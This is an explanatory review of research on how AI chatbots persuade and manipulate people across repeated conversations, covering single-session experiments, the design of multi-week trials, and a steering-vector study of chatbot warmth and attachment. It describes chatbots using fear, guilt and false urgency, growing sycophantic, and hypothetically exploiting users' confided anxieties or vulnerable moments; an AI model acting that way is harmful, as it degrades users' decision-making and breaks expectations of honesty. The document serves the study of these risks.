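# Testing whether AI can manipulate people over many sessions: repeated-contact experiments, panels of real users and simulated users

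## What can repeated contact add that one conversation cannot show?

Multi-session manipulation is manipulation that an AI system pursues across several separate conversations with the same person. Most of these systems are chatbots built on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to produce fluent replies. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which about a quarter of US adults and over half of UK adults reported using AI daily. Some chatbots also keep notes on what a user told them in earlier conversations. A chatbot with a commercial or political aim, or with an aim that nobody gave it on purpose, would have weeks to influence a user.

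Nearly all the experimental evidence on AI influence comes from single-session studies, in which a paid volunteer who has never used the chatbot talks to it once, usually for about ten minutes, and answers the same questions before and after. Some of these studies are very large, and they leave little doubt that chatbots can change people's opinions. But they can't show whether the hundredth conversation works like the first.

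### Manipulation and three things to measure

In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) define persuasion as influence that shapes a person's beliefs or actions and that the person could, at least in theory, resist. They distinguish rational persuasion, which supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, from manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Deception, or instilling false beliefs, is one form of manipulation. Using someone's guilt to get money from them is manipulation without deception, since the person need not come to believe anything false.

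Rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to tell apart in a transcript, even though their definitions are clear. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body. A questionnaire before and after that session would measure a change in the client's views, but not whether the evidence or the shaming caused it.

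For this reason, a second DeepMind paper, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), measures propensity and efficacy separately. Propensity is how often the model tries to manipulate, measured as the share of its replies that contain a manipulative cue. Efficacy is how much people's beliefs or behaviour change after they talk to the model, compared with people who did not. The paper calls this *persuasive* efficacy because honest argument may have caused some of the change.

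A third quantity is capability, the most the model could achieve if it tried, after someone had made a serious effort to bring the ability out. An inability argument claims that a system is safe in some respect because it lacks the capability to do the harm. Such an argument needs evidence about capability, because a model that seldom tries, or that achieved little under one set of instructions, may achieve much more under another.

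### What a single-session study does

The DeepMind team tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in nine experiments, one for each combination of subject (public policy, finance or health) and country (the UK, the US or India). The team asked each participant to rate their view on a scale from 0 to 100, then randomly assigned them to one of three groups.

Two of the three groups chatted with the model for at least five exchanges. In both, the model had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to oppose a policy. For the first group, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative techniques. For the second, they gave no instruction to manipulate and prohibited the model from deceiving the participant or inventing misinformation. The third group did not use the model and instead turned over information cards, which were also slanted towards one side of the question. The comparison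 therefore measures what a conversation adds to biased reading material, which is a harder test than a comparison with nothing at all.

Afterwards, everyone gave their view again and faced two choices with something at stake: whether to make a commitment in principle and whether to give money from their own bonus.

| Subject | What people judged | Commitment in principle | Commitment of money | Where conversation beat the cards |
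|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Support for a national policy | Sign a petition | Give part of the bonus to a civic group | Beliefs and the petition |
| Finance | How to split a sum between a safe fund and a risky one | Talk to a financial adviser | Stake a bonus on the chosen split | Beliefs and the stake |
| Health | Which of two food supplements to prefer | Talk to a health adviser | Trade part of the bonus for a trial supply | Reversals of belief, and only when the model had orders to manipulate |

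The civic groups, funds and supplements were all made up, which the researchers revealed at the end. They had barred participants from leaving the browser window to stop them from looking up the names.

As the table suggests, the model did best in finance and worst in health. In health, the version without orders to manipulate was less likely than the cards to strengthen a view that people already leaned towards. The health cards, written as reviews from a focus group, were unusually persuasive, which may partly explain this result. Results also varied by country, with significant differences in 22 of 24 follow-up comparisons between India and the two Western countries. A reassuring result from one subject in one country would therefore be weak evidence about other subjects and countries.

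More surprisingly, telling the model to manipulate people made it use more manipulative cues, but did not detectably change how far it moved them on public policy. A second language model checked the public-policy conversations for eight such cues, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the model was told to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it was given only the goal. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people, and maligning other groups with more. These correlations were not corrected for the number of tests, and the causation could be reversed, since the model may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting. Still, counting manipulative sentences is a poor substitute for measuring how the person changed.

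Other single-session studies measure persuasion in general, manipulative or otherwise. The largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Talking with GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, shifted opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message written by the same model. Extra training aimed at persuasion raised the effect by as much as 51%, and prompting the model to pack the conversation with facts and evidence raised it by 27%. Where these methods made a model more persuasive, they also made it less accurate.

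The training result shows how far a model's efficacy can fall below its capability. One small open model moved people by about 6 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers then added a second model to choose from a dozen or more candidate replies at each turn the one it predicted would be most persuasive, and the effect rose to about 9 points. A team that skipped this step would have reported the lower figure for the same underlying model.

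Newer models have persuaded people more than a real campaign video and skilled human persuaders did. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven such models in two experiments with 19,145 people. On immigration, a chat with a model raised support for the policy in question by 20 percentage points, compared with about 14 for the video. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared models with skilled persuaders who had a financial incentive to succeed. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours on research. The AI still beat them by 4.6 points, and it beat professional canvassers by 5.9. In a separate test, people could donate from a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers raised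 the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by about 21.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. An unconstrained model made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to a debater's message length and typing speed, it made about 12, and its advantage over debaters who had trained against it disappeared.

### Effects that last and effects that accumulate

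Some single-session studies include a later follow-up. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained after a month. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level they could not distinguish from zero. Four and a half months after the donation test, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about whether to donate.

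*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a much smaller study, reports a more dramatic result. In it, 53 people in Hong Kong rated how immoral certain acts were on a nine-point scale, including a manager's promotion of a relative despite her poor performance. Each person then discussed four cases with a chatbot that secretly pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, and four with a chatbot that kept to neutral talk. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 immediately and was 6.8 two weeks later, among the 47 who came back. When it argued for strictness, which happened for only 26 of them, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7.

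The abstract describes an effect that grew stronger over the fortnight. The averages moved further in the chatbot's direction after the conversation, but in neither case was this later change statistically significant, so it is safer to conclude only that the effect lasted. The design also leaves another possible explanation for the shift, because extreme ratings tend to move back towards the middle when people give them a second time, and the chatbot was pushing towards the middle too. The neutral cases started near the midpoint and would show little of this. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule it out as the explanation.

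Even taken at face value, these follow-ups show only that one conversation can have a lasting effect, not how much a second conversation on the same subject would add. The addition could be large. If each conversation moves a person by the same *d* points, on top of whatever remains from earlier ones, and a share *r* of any shift survives until the next conversation, the total after *n* conversations is *d*(1 − *r*ⁿ)/(1 − *r*). If 40% of a shift remains after a month and it fades at a constant rate, about 80% survives from one week to the next. Weekly conversations would then push the total towards five times *d*, so a 10-point effect would grow towards 50 points, enough to turn a firm opponent into a supporter.

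Suppose instead that each new conversation only brings the person back to where the first one left them, so the total never rises above 10 points. The same one-month follow-up result is consistent with both possibilities.

Neither figure is likely to be exactly right. An argument probably won't work as well the tenth time someone hears it as the first, which counts against the larger figure. But the effect does not seem to fade at a steady rate. At 40% a month, almost nothing would be left after ten months, yet the AI in the comparison with experts kept 14% of its effect. The two studies used different models and issues, so their figures can't be joined into a single curve, but if some of the effect lasts that long, later conversations would have more to build on. We still don't know how much a second, fifth or twentieth conversation would add.

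Having the same people take part several times is not enough to show what repeated contact adds. Many of the people in the comparison with experts took part more than once, but each new session within a study covered a new issue. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues say that future work still needs to examine whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset that follows people through several waves of persuasive conversation with AI, criticizes studies in this field for often treating a change of attitude as a single end-point.

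### What repetition could add, and what it could take away

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) point out in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* that single-session studies could overstate or understate AI's persuasive effect. These studies guarantee a persuasive conversation, which seldom happens in ordinary use, but they leave out the familiarity and repetition that come with ordinary use.

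Most obviously, repeated contact gives trust time to grow. El-Sayed and colleagues count trust and rapport among the main mechanisms of AI persuasion, and note that they make people more receptive to manipulation as well as to honest arguments. People also tend to disclose more as their trust grows. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues ran a five-day trial in which 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships. Participants' feelings of closeness and the amount they revealed about themselves both rose from session to session.

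A chatbot with memory can use what people reveal to it. For example, a person who is prone to anxiety may be an easier target for scare stories, and a chatbot could learn of the anxiety in week one and exploit it in week six. The evidence for this is weaker than intuition suggests. In the political experiments of Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point to their effect, and in the five-day trial people grew close to a chatbot that remembered nothing about as fast as to one with memory. But the models in the political experiments had only a few survey answers to work with, and the chatbot in the trial had at most four days of notes, so neither study tested what a chatbot could do with months of confidences.

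Repeated contact also lets a chatbot repeat its message. It can make far more claims in fifty conversations than in one, which could make it more persuasive if the number of claims drives persuasion. But claims spread over two months may have less effect than the same claims made within fifteen minutes.

Repeated contact also lets a chatbot choose when to try to persuade someone. In a survey experiment, it has to argue with participants in whatever mood they arrive. A chatbot that someone consults every day could wait to raise the subject until the evening after that person loses their job. El-Sayed and colleagues list the timing of a message among the factors that affect how susceptible a person is.

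Someone who agrees to a trivial request today may find a slightly larger one natural next week, and El-Sayed and colleagues warn that long interactions allow persuasion in steps too small to notice. The donation test gave a hint of this even within one short chat. Participants rated the AI 12.6 points higher than the canvassers on "commitment escalation", the tactic of building up from small requests. But they also rated it higher on every other tactic, so the score may reflect a general sense that the AI had won them over.

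Several processes take longer than a single session to have an effect. One is habituation, in which a response weakens as its cause becomes familiar. Habituation can affect some responses more than others. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that over four weeks, people grew sadder when conversations with an AI ended, while their sense of connection to it declined.

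Detection may matter more when contact is repeated. A chatbot that keeps returning to one theme gives its user many chances to notice, and suspicion makes people harder to persuade. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, showed some participants a short warning that language models can have instructions to persuade and may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning cut the change in people's views by 48%. Telling them which way the model would argue made no detectable further difference. The warning came just before a single conversation, so it is unknown how long its protection lasts. But a user who realizes in week two that the chatbot is trying to persuade them could remain suspicious in every later session. A single-session test can't show this, or how users respond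 to the chatbot once they have had time to think over what it said.

People forget between sessions. The follow-ups give a rough estimate of how quickly the effect fades, with more than half gone within a month and most of it within a year. A chatbot that can raise its subject only occasionally may spend much of its effort restoring what has faded.

Repeated contact also gives people the chance to leave. Nearly a tenth of those who completed the first day of the five-day trial did not finish the week, although finishing earned them a bonus. Being able to close a pushy chatbot and open another protects ordinary users, but dropout complicates the research because the people who remain are probably the ones who liked the chatbot best.

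Three kinds of study could show how these forces balance out. A repeated-contact experiment randomly assigns people to a model and has them talk to it several times. A product panel follows people who use real AI products and repeatedly surveys them or records their usage. A study with simulated users replaces the person with another language model, sometimes one with stored beliefs and memories, so no human has to take part in weeks of conversation.

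## How must a repeated-contact experiment be designed to isolate the effect of repetition?

To find out what repeated contact adds, researchers need to assign people at random to four groups. Two groups talk with a steered model, which pushes people in a chosen direction. One of these groups has many conversations and the other has only one. The remaining two groups have the same numbers of conversations with a neutral model. Everyone answers the same questions at the start and at the end.

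Suppose people's answers move by the following invented amounts on a 100-point scale, where positive numbers mean movement towards the position the steered model argues for.

| | Steered model | Neutral model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many conversations | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| One conversation | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The repetition effect is the difference between the two differences:

(repeated steered − repeated neutral) − (single steered − single neutral) = (6 − 1) − (4 − 0) = 1 point.

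Researchers would get a different answer with fewer groups. With only the group that talked to the steered model many times, they would report a change of 6 points. Adding the repeated neutral group would reduce that to 5, but they still wouldn't know that a single conversation could have produced 4 of those points. With only the two steered groups, they would report a repetition effect of 2 points, because they would include the 1 point that people drifted without steering. The repetition effect can also be negative if people tire of the chatbot or realize what it is doing.

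### What the neutral groups are for

Over several weeks, people change their answers for many reasons besides the chatbot. They follow the news, they think about a subject because a survey raised it, and those who gave extreme answers tend to give milder ones the next time. This drift towards the middle is the biggest problem when the model argues against each person's initial belief. Orchinik and Rand, whose model did this with most participants, warn that their before-and-after changes are therefore not clean estimates of persuasion. Comparing their randomly assigned groups avoids the problem, because answers drift in both.

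In the five-day trial by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, people grew closer to their chatbot about as fast whether or not it had memory. A before-and-after comparison of only those whose chatbot had memory could have misled a researcher into crediting the memory. Akbulut and colleagues attribute the rise to repeated exposure, which is plausible. But everyone had five conversations and answered the same questions after each one, so practice with the questions may also have contributed. Adding a group with fewer conversations would help to separate the two effects.

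Researchers also have to decide what "neutral" means. If the steered model argues for a universal basic income, the neutral model could discuss the policy even-handedly or talk about something else. With an even-handed model, both groups spend weeks thinking about the policy, so any difference between them comes from the slant. An off-topic comparison would also include the effect of thinking about the policy. Velez and colleagues used an ordinary assistant as the comparison in their eight-week experiment on basic income. In an earlier pilot on social media, they compared a model that argued for its benefits with one that gave both sides.

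The steering also has to stay constant for weeks, which is hard because users can change how a chatbot behaves just by asking. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, who ran the four-week trial in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested this with simulated requests such as "talk to me like we're close friends". These requests shifted the model's warmth by about 4 points on a ten-point scale when a written instruction had set its manner. When the researchers altered the model's internal activity directly, the shift was under a quarter of a point, although they ran this test at a stronger setting than the trial used.

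### When the single conversation should happen

If the single conversation takes place at the start and everyone answers the final questions a month later, its effect has had a month to fade, while people in the repeated groups may have finished their last conversation minutes earlier. The measured effect of repetition would then include the advantage of a more recent conversation. To avoid this, researchers can hold the single conversation on the same day as the repeated groups' last session, then question everyone both immediately and some weeks later.

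Even then, people in the single-conversation groups are using their chatbot for the first time, while those in the repeated groups know theirs well. A fifth group can separate the effects of familiarity and repeated argument. Its members talk to a neutral chatbot in every session except the last, when the same chatbot starts to steer them. If they move further than people who are steered in a single conversation with a new chatbot, familiarity has made a single attempt more effective. If the group that was steered repeatedly moves further still, the earlier steering had an additional effect.

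Velez and colleagues had a group much like this one, which used the ordinary assistant for eight weeks and then had one persuasive conversation about basic income. But that conversation was with a separate chatbot inside the final survey, so any trust in the assistant may not have carried over. That chatbot also argued openly and at length, whereas the repeated steering in the other group was covert and limited to a sentence or two at a time. The two groups differed in the style and length of the persuasion as well as the number of sessions, so the gap between them does not isolate the effect of repetition.

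Kirk and colleagues came closer to the four-group design. They ran one study in which 2,028 people signed up to talk to a model every weekday for four weeks and another in which 1,506 people had a single session. Within each study, they randomly assigned people to one of five versions of the model, from cold and formal to very warm. But they did not randomly assign people to the studies, so, as they note, comparisons between the two are not causal. This matters less for estimating a repetition effect than for comparing the two samples directly, because subtracting one version's result from another's within each study removes any difference in where the samples started. It does not remove a difference in how easily the model could influence them. Their main comparison was also between models steered to be warm and models steered to be cold, so it does not measure how either differs from an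 ordinary chatbot.

Other trials have different gaps. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) assigned 1,400 US adults to a flattering chatbot, a challenging one, a neutral one or none at all. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks. This design can separate the effect of flattery from that of regular chatting, but without single-conversation groups it can't show how much of the effect one session would have had. In *Talk2AI*, 770 Italians had four weekly conversations with one of four models, all instructed to point out fallacies in the person's arguments. The trial had no neutral or single-conversation group, so the researchers can compare the models but can't calculate a repetition effect.

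### Being assigned to influence and receiving it

Over several weeks, some people assigned to be influenced never are, because they skip sessions or because the model waits for a natural opening and may never find one. Researchers therefore report two kinds of effect.

The intention-to-treat effect is the average result for everyone assigned to the steered model minus the average for everyone assigned to the neutral one, whether or not they received any steering. It keeps the groups as the random assignment made them, so they differ only by chance and by the assignment itself. The complier effect is an estimate for the people who received the influence because of their assignment:

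complier effect = intention-to-treat effect ÷ difference in exposure between the groups.

In the eight-week experiment, being assigned to the steered assistant moved people by 0.034 standard deviations (SD). It also raised the share who heard the assistant argue its side at least once by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives a complier effect of about 0.07 SD.

The division is valid only under two assumptions. Monotonicity means that nobody would hear the argument if assigned to the neutral model but miss it if assigned to the steered one. This is safe here because fewer than 1% of people assigned to the neutral model heard it argue that side. The exclusion restriction means that assignment affects people's answers only by exposing them to the argument, which is less certain. The researchers counted people as exposed only if the model had clearly taken its assigned side. That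 was true for 44% of people assigned to the steered model, but 60% had at least one conversation in which it mentioned basic income. If the hedged mentions also changed people's answers, the calculation wrongly attributes those changes to the people counted as exposed and makes the complier effect too large.

The complier effect also does not distinguish between people who heard the argument once and people who heard it ten times. It applies only to people whose conversations gave the assistant a chance to make the argument, and they may differ from everyone else.

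A third quantity, the treatment-by-time slope, shows whether the effect grows from session to session. Researchers estimate it with a model of this form:

answer = *a* + *b* × steered + *c* × session + *e* × (steered × session).

"Steered" is 1 for people with the steered model and 0 for the others. The term *c* is the drift per session that both groups share, and the slope *e* is the number of points by which the gap between the groups widens each session. If the gap starts at 4 points and *e* is 0.05, the gap will reach about 5 points after twenty sessions. Kirk and colleagues also let each person have their own starting point and rate of change, so that a few unusual people would not distort the average.

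Estimating the slope takes fewer groups than estimating the full repetition effect because the first session of the repeated groups replaces the single-conversation groups. But by session twenty, some participants have left and the rest have had more practice with the questions. A straight line can also hide an effect that rises for a week and then stops rising. Changing the study partway through also makes early and late sessions harder to compare. Five weeks into their experiment, Velez and colleagues added a daily economics story and suggested topics because too few people were hearing the argument. Making the change in every group kept the comparison between groups fair, but the later weeks no longer tested quite the same thing as the earlier ones.

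### How many people the experiment needs

For a comparison of two groups, the number of people needed in each is approximately

*n* = 15.7(1 − *ρ*²)/*d*²,

where *d* is the smallest effect worth detecting, in SDs, and *ρ* is the correlation between people's answers at the start and at the end. The formula gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The 15.7 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², in which 1.96 is the threshold for the 5% test and 0.84 provides the 80% chance. A high *ρ* helps because most of the variation in people's final answers is then predictable from their first ones, and researchers can subtract it.

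Detecting a repetition effect takes more people than detecting an effect of the same size in the two-group comparison, because the repetition effect combines four averages, each with its own random error. Each of the four groups must be twice as large, so the experiment needs four times as many people in total.

| Smallest effect (*d*) | Correlation (*ρ*) | Per group, steered against neutral | Per group, repetition effect | Total for all four groups |
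|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 175 | 349 | About 1,400 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 6,280 | 12,560 | About 50,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.8 | 2,260 | 4,520 | About 18,000 |

If the standard deviation on the 100-point scale is 25 points, the hypothetical repetition effect of 1 point is only 0.04 standard deviations. Detecting it would take about 28,000 people, even with a correlation of 0.8.

Akbulut and colleagues planned for effects of 0.3 SD but aimed for 380 people per group instead of 175, because they wanted a 90% chance of detection and had to allow for testing many outcomes. Their trial could easily have missed an effect of 0.1 SD. The eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues could detect much smaller effects. Its main comparison had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.05 SD. The researchers had up to six earlier measurements of each person's view on basic income, which, with other information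 about the participants, cut the random error roughly in half. Without this data, they would have needed about four times as many people to get the same precision.

### People who leave

Every repeated-contact experiment loses participants, but length is only one reason. Two large single-session experiments in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) lost 3% to 4% of participants after assignment. Another single-session study, *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), used spoken conversation and lost 29%, probably because of technical problems. The studies count losses from different starting points, so their rates are only roughly comparable.

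| Study | Contact | Counted from | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* | One conversation | Assignment | 3–4% |
| *The AI's Poker Face* | One spoken conversation | First attention check | 29% |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Five days | End of first session | 10% |
| Kirk and colleagues | Every weekday for four weeks | First conversation | 9% |
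| Ibrahim and colleagues | 12 conversations in three weeks | Assignment to a chatbot | 16% |
| Velez and colleagues | Eight weeks | Assignment | 19% |
| *Talk2AI* | Four weekly conversations | Registration | 69% |

Dropout makes the results less precise, but it biases them only if different kinds of people leave different groups. Suppose a steered model moves half of its users by 6 points and the other half not at all, for an average of 3. If a fifth of the unmoved half quit, the average among those who remain is about 3.3. The measured effect has risen by a third of a point, a third of the repetition effect in the invented example, even though the model has become no more persuasive.

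Equal dropout rates don't rule out this bias, since one group could lose its sceptics while the other loses its enthusiasts. Velez and colleagues therefore checked whether the people who stayed in each group had similar starting views and habits, and found no sign of a difference. They had also reduced the problem by having everyone use the platform for four weeks before assigning groups. Of 4,423 people who enrolled, 3,196 were still active enough to qualify. Losing people before assignment makes the sample less typical of the public, but it can't bias the comparison between groups.

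Dropout is especially likely to distort the measured effect of repetition, because more people will quit over twenty sessions than over one. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, 16% of those with a chatbot left, compared with 10% of those who only had to complete two surveys. Dropout did not differ significantly among the three chatbot groups, but if all four groups were of similar size, a gap this large between the chatbot users and the survey-only group would be unlikely to arise by chance. Researchers can make the demands more equal by giving the single-conversation groups other tasks, such as puzzles, on the days when the repeated groups chat.

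Some researchers correct for dropout afterwards. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to fictional characters, but only 37% answered again about a year later. The researchers used a Heckman correction, which estimates how likely each person was to return and adjusts the results. This correction depends on correctly modelling why people leave. No adjustment can recover the missing effect if the people a chatbot harmed most are the least likely to answer and nothing in their first survey predicted the harm.

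### Questions that change the answers

Asking people about basic income every week may lead them to form an opinion they would not otherwise have had. It may also make them stick to their earlier answers for consistency, or guess what the study is about. If these effects are equal in every group, they cancel out when researchers subtract one group's results from another's, but they don't cancel out if the questions put people on their guard against the steered model in particular. Velez and colleagues asked only one question about basic income in each weekly survey and placed it among questions on other policies. Researchers could also question a randomly chosen half of the participants only at the end and see whether the effect differs.

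People can also come to understand a question differently as they get to know a chatbot. Someone who agrees in the first week that it "really understands me" may mean that it follows their sentences, but after a month they may mean something closer to friendship. The score could then rise even though what the researchers meant to measure hadn't changed, or stay level even though it had.

*Talk2AI* tested for this with a questionnaire about trust in language models. The researchers checked whether each question related to overall trust in the same way in all four weeks, and whether people with the same level of trust gave the same answers each time. Requiring the answers to match worsened the statistical fit only slightly, within the limit the researchers accepted. This gives limited support for comparing the scores over time, because the questionnaire fitted the data only moderately well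 even before they added these requirements.

Scoring people's own messages could reduce the reliance on questionnaires, but it can miss psychological states that users don't express, as Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) caution in *Long-term Measurements*. They also point out that people may talk to a chatbot differently when they know researchers are recording the conversation, which affects every experiment of this kind.

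### What participants cost

Akbulut and colleagues paid participants $20 an hour. Someone who finished the trial spent about 26 minutes on an initial survey and 26 minutes on each of five sessions, or 2.6 hours in all, and earned $52 plus a $4 bonus, or $56.

The eight-week experiment cost about the same per person. In its treatment and final phases, a participant could earn $32 for holding at least ten conversations a week for eight weeks, $14 for seven weekly surveys and $10 for the final survey, which also adds up to $56.

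At that price, the 18,000 people needed to detect a repetition effect of 0.05 SD would cost about $1 million, assuming the single-conversation groups also spend their time on surveys and other tasks. To keep 18,000 after losing 19%, researchers would have to start with more than 22,000 and pay many of them for part of the study.

These sums leave out most of the work. Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million registered voters to enrol their 4,423 participants, and paid them to complete surveys and tasks during the four weeks before assignment. They also built a chatbot platform with web search, file uploads and voice conversations, and tested its two models on another 1,000 people. Akbulut and colleagues paid people for the initial survey even when they did not invite them back. The sums also exclude the cost of running the models, monitoring conversations and paying staff.

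Payment also changes what the experiment measures, because it keeps people talking to a chatbot they might otherwise have abandoned. The results show what a model can do with users who stay, but provide little evidence about whether it could have kept them without payment.

### What researchers may do to people

Participants have to know what they are agreeing to, but knowing more may make them harder to influence. Before the eight-week experiment, Velez and colleagues told people they might encounter persuasive information. The warning that Orchinik and Rand tested roughly halved the effect of the conversation that followed. A line in a consent form signed weeks earlier probably protects people less, but people who have had no warning may still be easier to persuade than any group researchers can ethically study. Because every group gets the same consent form, comparing groups can't show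 how much the form reduced the effect.

Researchers who conceal the steering should explain it afterwards. Akbulut and colleagues told all participants, including those who left early, which group they had been in and why, and let them have their data deleted. Kirk and colleagues gave participants educational material every week and a longer explanation at the end. Weekly explanations protect people sooner, but in a study of manipulation they could undo the influence between sessions or reveal the study's purpose. Waiting until the end leaves people under the influence for longer, and an explanation may not fully reverse it. In the pilot by Velez and colleagues, the effect of the slant in favour of social media was still detectable three weeks after it was first measured, although the researchers had since switched the slant off.

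Someone has to watch for harm while the experiment runs. Kirk and colleagues provided a "Report Harm" button that ended the session and alerted the researchers, and people used it only for technical problems. Velez and colleagues set up instant alerts for sensitive or unsafe conversations. In their social-media instructions, they also told the model to stop arguing and offer help if a user showed signs of distress. Akbulut and colleagues ran a two-day pilot with 119 people and found that their model sometimes escalated the emotional content of a conversation, so they changed its instructions before the main trial.

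These precautions are sensible, but they remove some of the behaviour that a study of manipulation most needs to measure. A manipulative model might well escalate people's emotions on purpose or press harder when they are distressed. If a trial with these safeguards finds no effect, the result applies only to the model with them in place.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that experiments should have safeguards to ensure that the model can't manipulate participants. An experiment on manipulation can't fully meet that standard, since some manipulation has to take place for researchers to measure it. They can limit the harm by choosing beliefs with little at stake, keeping sums of money small and deciding in advance what decline in a participant's wellbeing will end the study. They can try to change someone's view of a policy or persuade them to give away part of a bonus, but they can't spend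 two months trying to separate a lonely person from their family or savings, even though that is the kind of harm that makes multi-session manipulation worth testing for.

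## What have experiments found about relationship-building?

Most repeated-contact experiments so far have studied relationship-building, the growth of trust, attachment, reliance or self-disclosure over time, rather than manipulation itself. Researchers can study how people grow attached to a chatbot without letting it do them serious harm. A chatbot may be able to manipulate people through their attachment to it, but the attachment is not itself evidence of manipulation. To test for manipulation, an experiment also has to measure whether people comply with the chatbot's requests and whether they do so because of the attachment.

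### Setting a chatbot's warmth

Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector to make the five versions of the model in their four-week trial. A steering vector is a list of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour when added to the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text.

They trained the vector on about 16,000 examples. Each example paired two replies to the same message, one that sought a relationship and one that avoided it. A relationship-seeking reply might make a joke, claim feelings or personal experiences, or show interest in the user's life. The training adjusted the vector until adding it made the warm replies more likely than in the unaltered model, and subtracting it made the cold replies more likely. A single multiplier, *λ*, then set the strength:

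steered activity = original activity + *λ* × steering vector.

The trial set *λ* to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, ranging from cold and formal to very warm, with the model behaving as usual at 0. This kind of steering needs access to a model's internals, so Kirk and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model from Meta, far smaller than the leading ones.

When 297 people rated conversations at different settings, they perceived more warmth as *λ* rose. The model also became more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they want to hear. Its score on a standard sycophancy test rose from 37% at *λ* = −1.5 to 89% at *λ* = 1.5, settings slightly beyond those in the trial. Some of the attachment people formed to the warm versions may therefore have been a response to flattery.

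### Appeal fades while attachment persists

After every session, participants rated the model on scales from 0 to 100. In the first session, they found the warm versions (*λ* above 0) 11 points more engaging than the cold ones (*λ* below 0). By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. About half of the narrowing came from people tiring of the warm versions, and the rest from people coming to like the cold ones. Participants rated the warm and cold versions about equally helpful throughout.

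Attachment changed differently. At the end of each week, participants rated how much they agreed that they felt sad their conversations were over for the week, which the researchers call separation distress. Averaged over the month, ratings were 6 points higher with the warm versions than with the cold ones. Ratings rose by about 2 points a week among all participants, and the gap between warm and cold widened by a little under a point a week.

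Most of that rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the model for good. In the previous three weeks, "finished this week" had meant only a break until Monday, so the final week's answers were to a different question. The rise is therefore weaker evidence of steadily deepening attachment than the weekly average suggests. The difference between the warm and cold versions is more reliable, because participants in both groups were about to lose the model.

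Kirk and colleagues also wanted evidence beyond self-reported feelings. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish at once. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time without extra pay. Even so, 44% chose to say goodbye, and they reported more separation distress than those who did not (66 points against 36).

Some of this could be ordinary politeness. But in the separate single-session study, the odds of a goodbye were half as high, with roughly 28% of participants saying one. The table compares the effect of warmth in one session with its effect over a month of sessions.

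| Outcome | Effect of warmth after one session | Effect of warmth after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | 11 points | 4 points |
| Choosing to say goodbye | None detected | Detected, with most goodbyes to the moderately warm version |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | 1.3 points, not significant | 5.8 points |
| Belief that AI is conscious | 0.9 points, not significant | 4.9 points |

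A developer who tested these models for one day would have overstated their lasting appeal almost threefold and missed the effect on goodbyes. The last two rows are less conclusive. People in the single-session study answered those questions a month after their conversation, while those in the four-week trial answered right after their last one, so part of the difference may be that the experience was fresher for the four-week group. Both groups made the goodbye choice at the end of a session, so that comparison doesn't have this problem. However, people were not randomly assigned between the two studies, which weakens the goodbye comparison as well as the last two rows.

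The coldest version drew more goodbyes than expected, enough that warm and cold versions did not differ significantly in goodbyes on average. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version, 16% felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

The effect peaked at *λ* = 0.5 on most measures, and the warmest version put some people off. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 commercial and open models on the same scale and found that the typical 2025 model behaved like their own at *λ* = 0.28. Ordinary chatbots were therefore already fairly close to the setting that produced the most attachment, and the scores had been rising year by year. Developers usually train models on people's reactions to brief conversations, where warmth appeals most.

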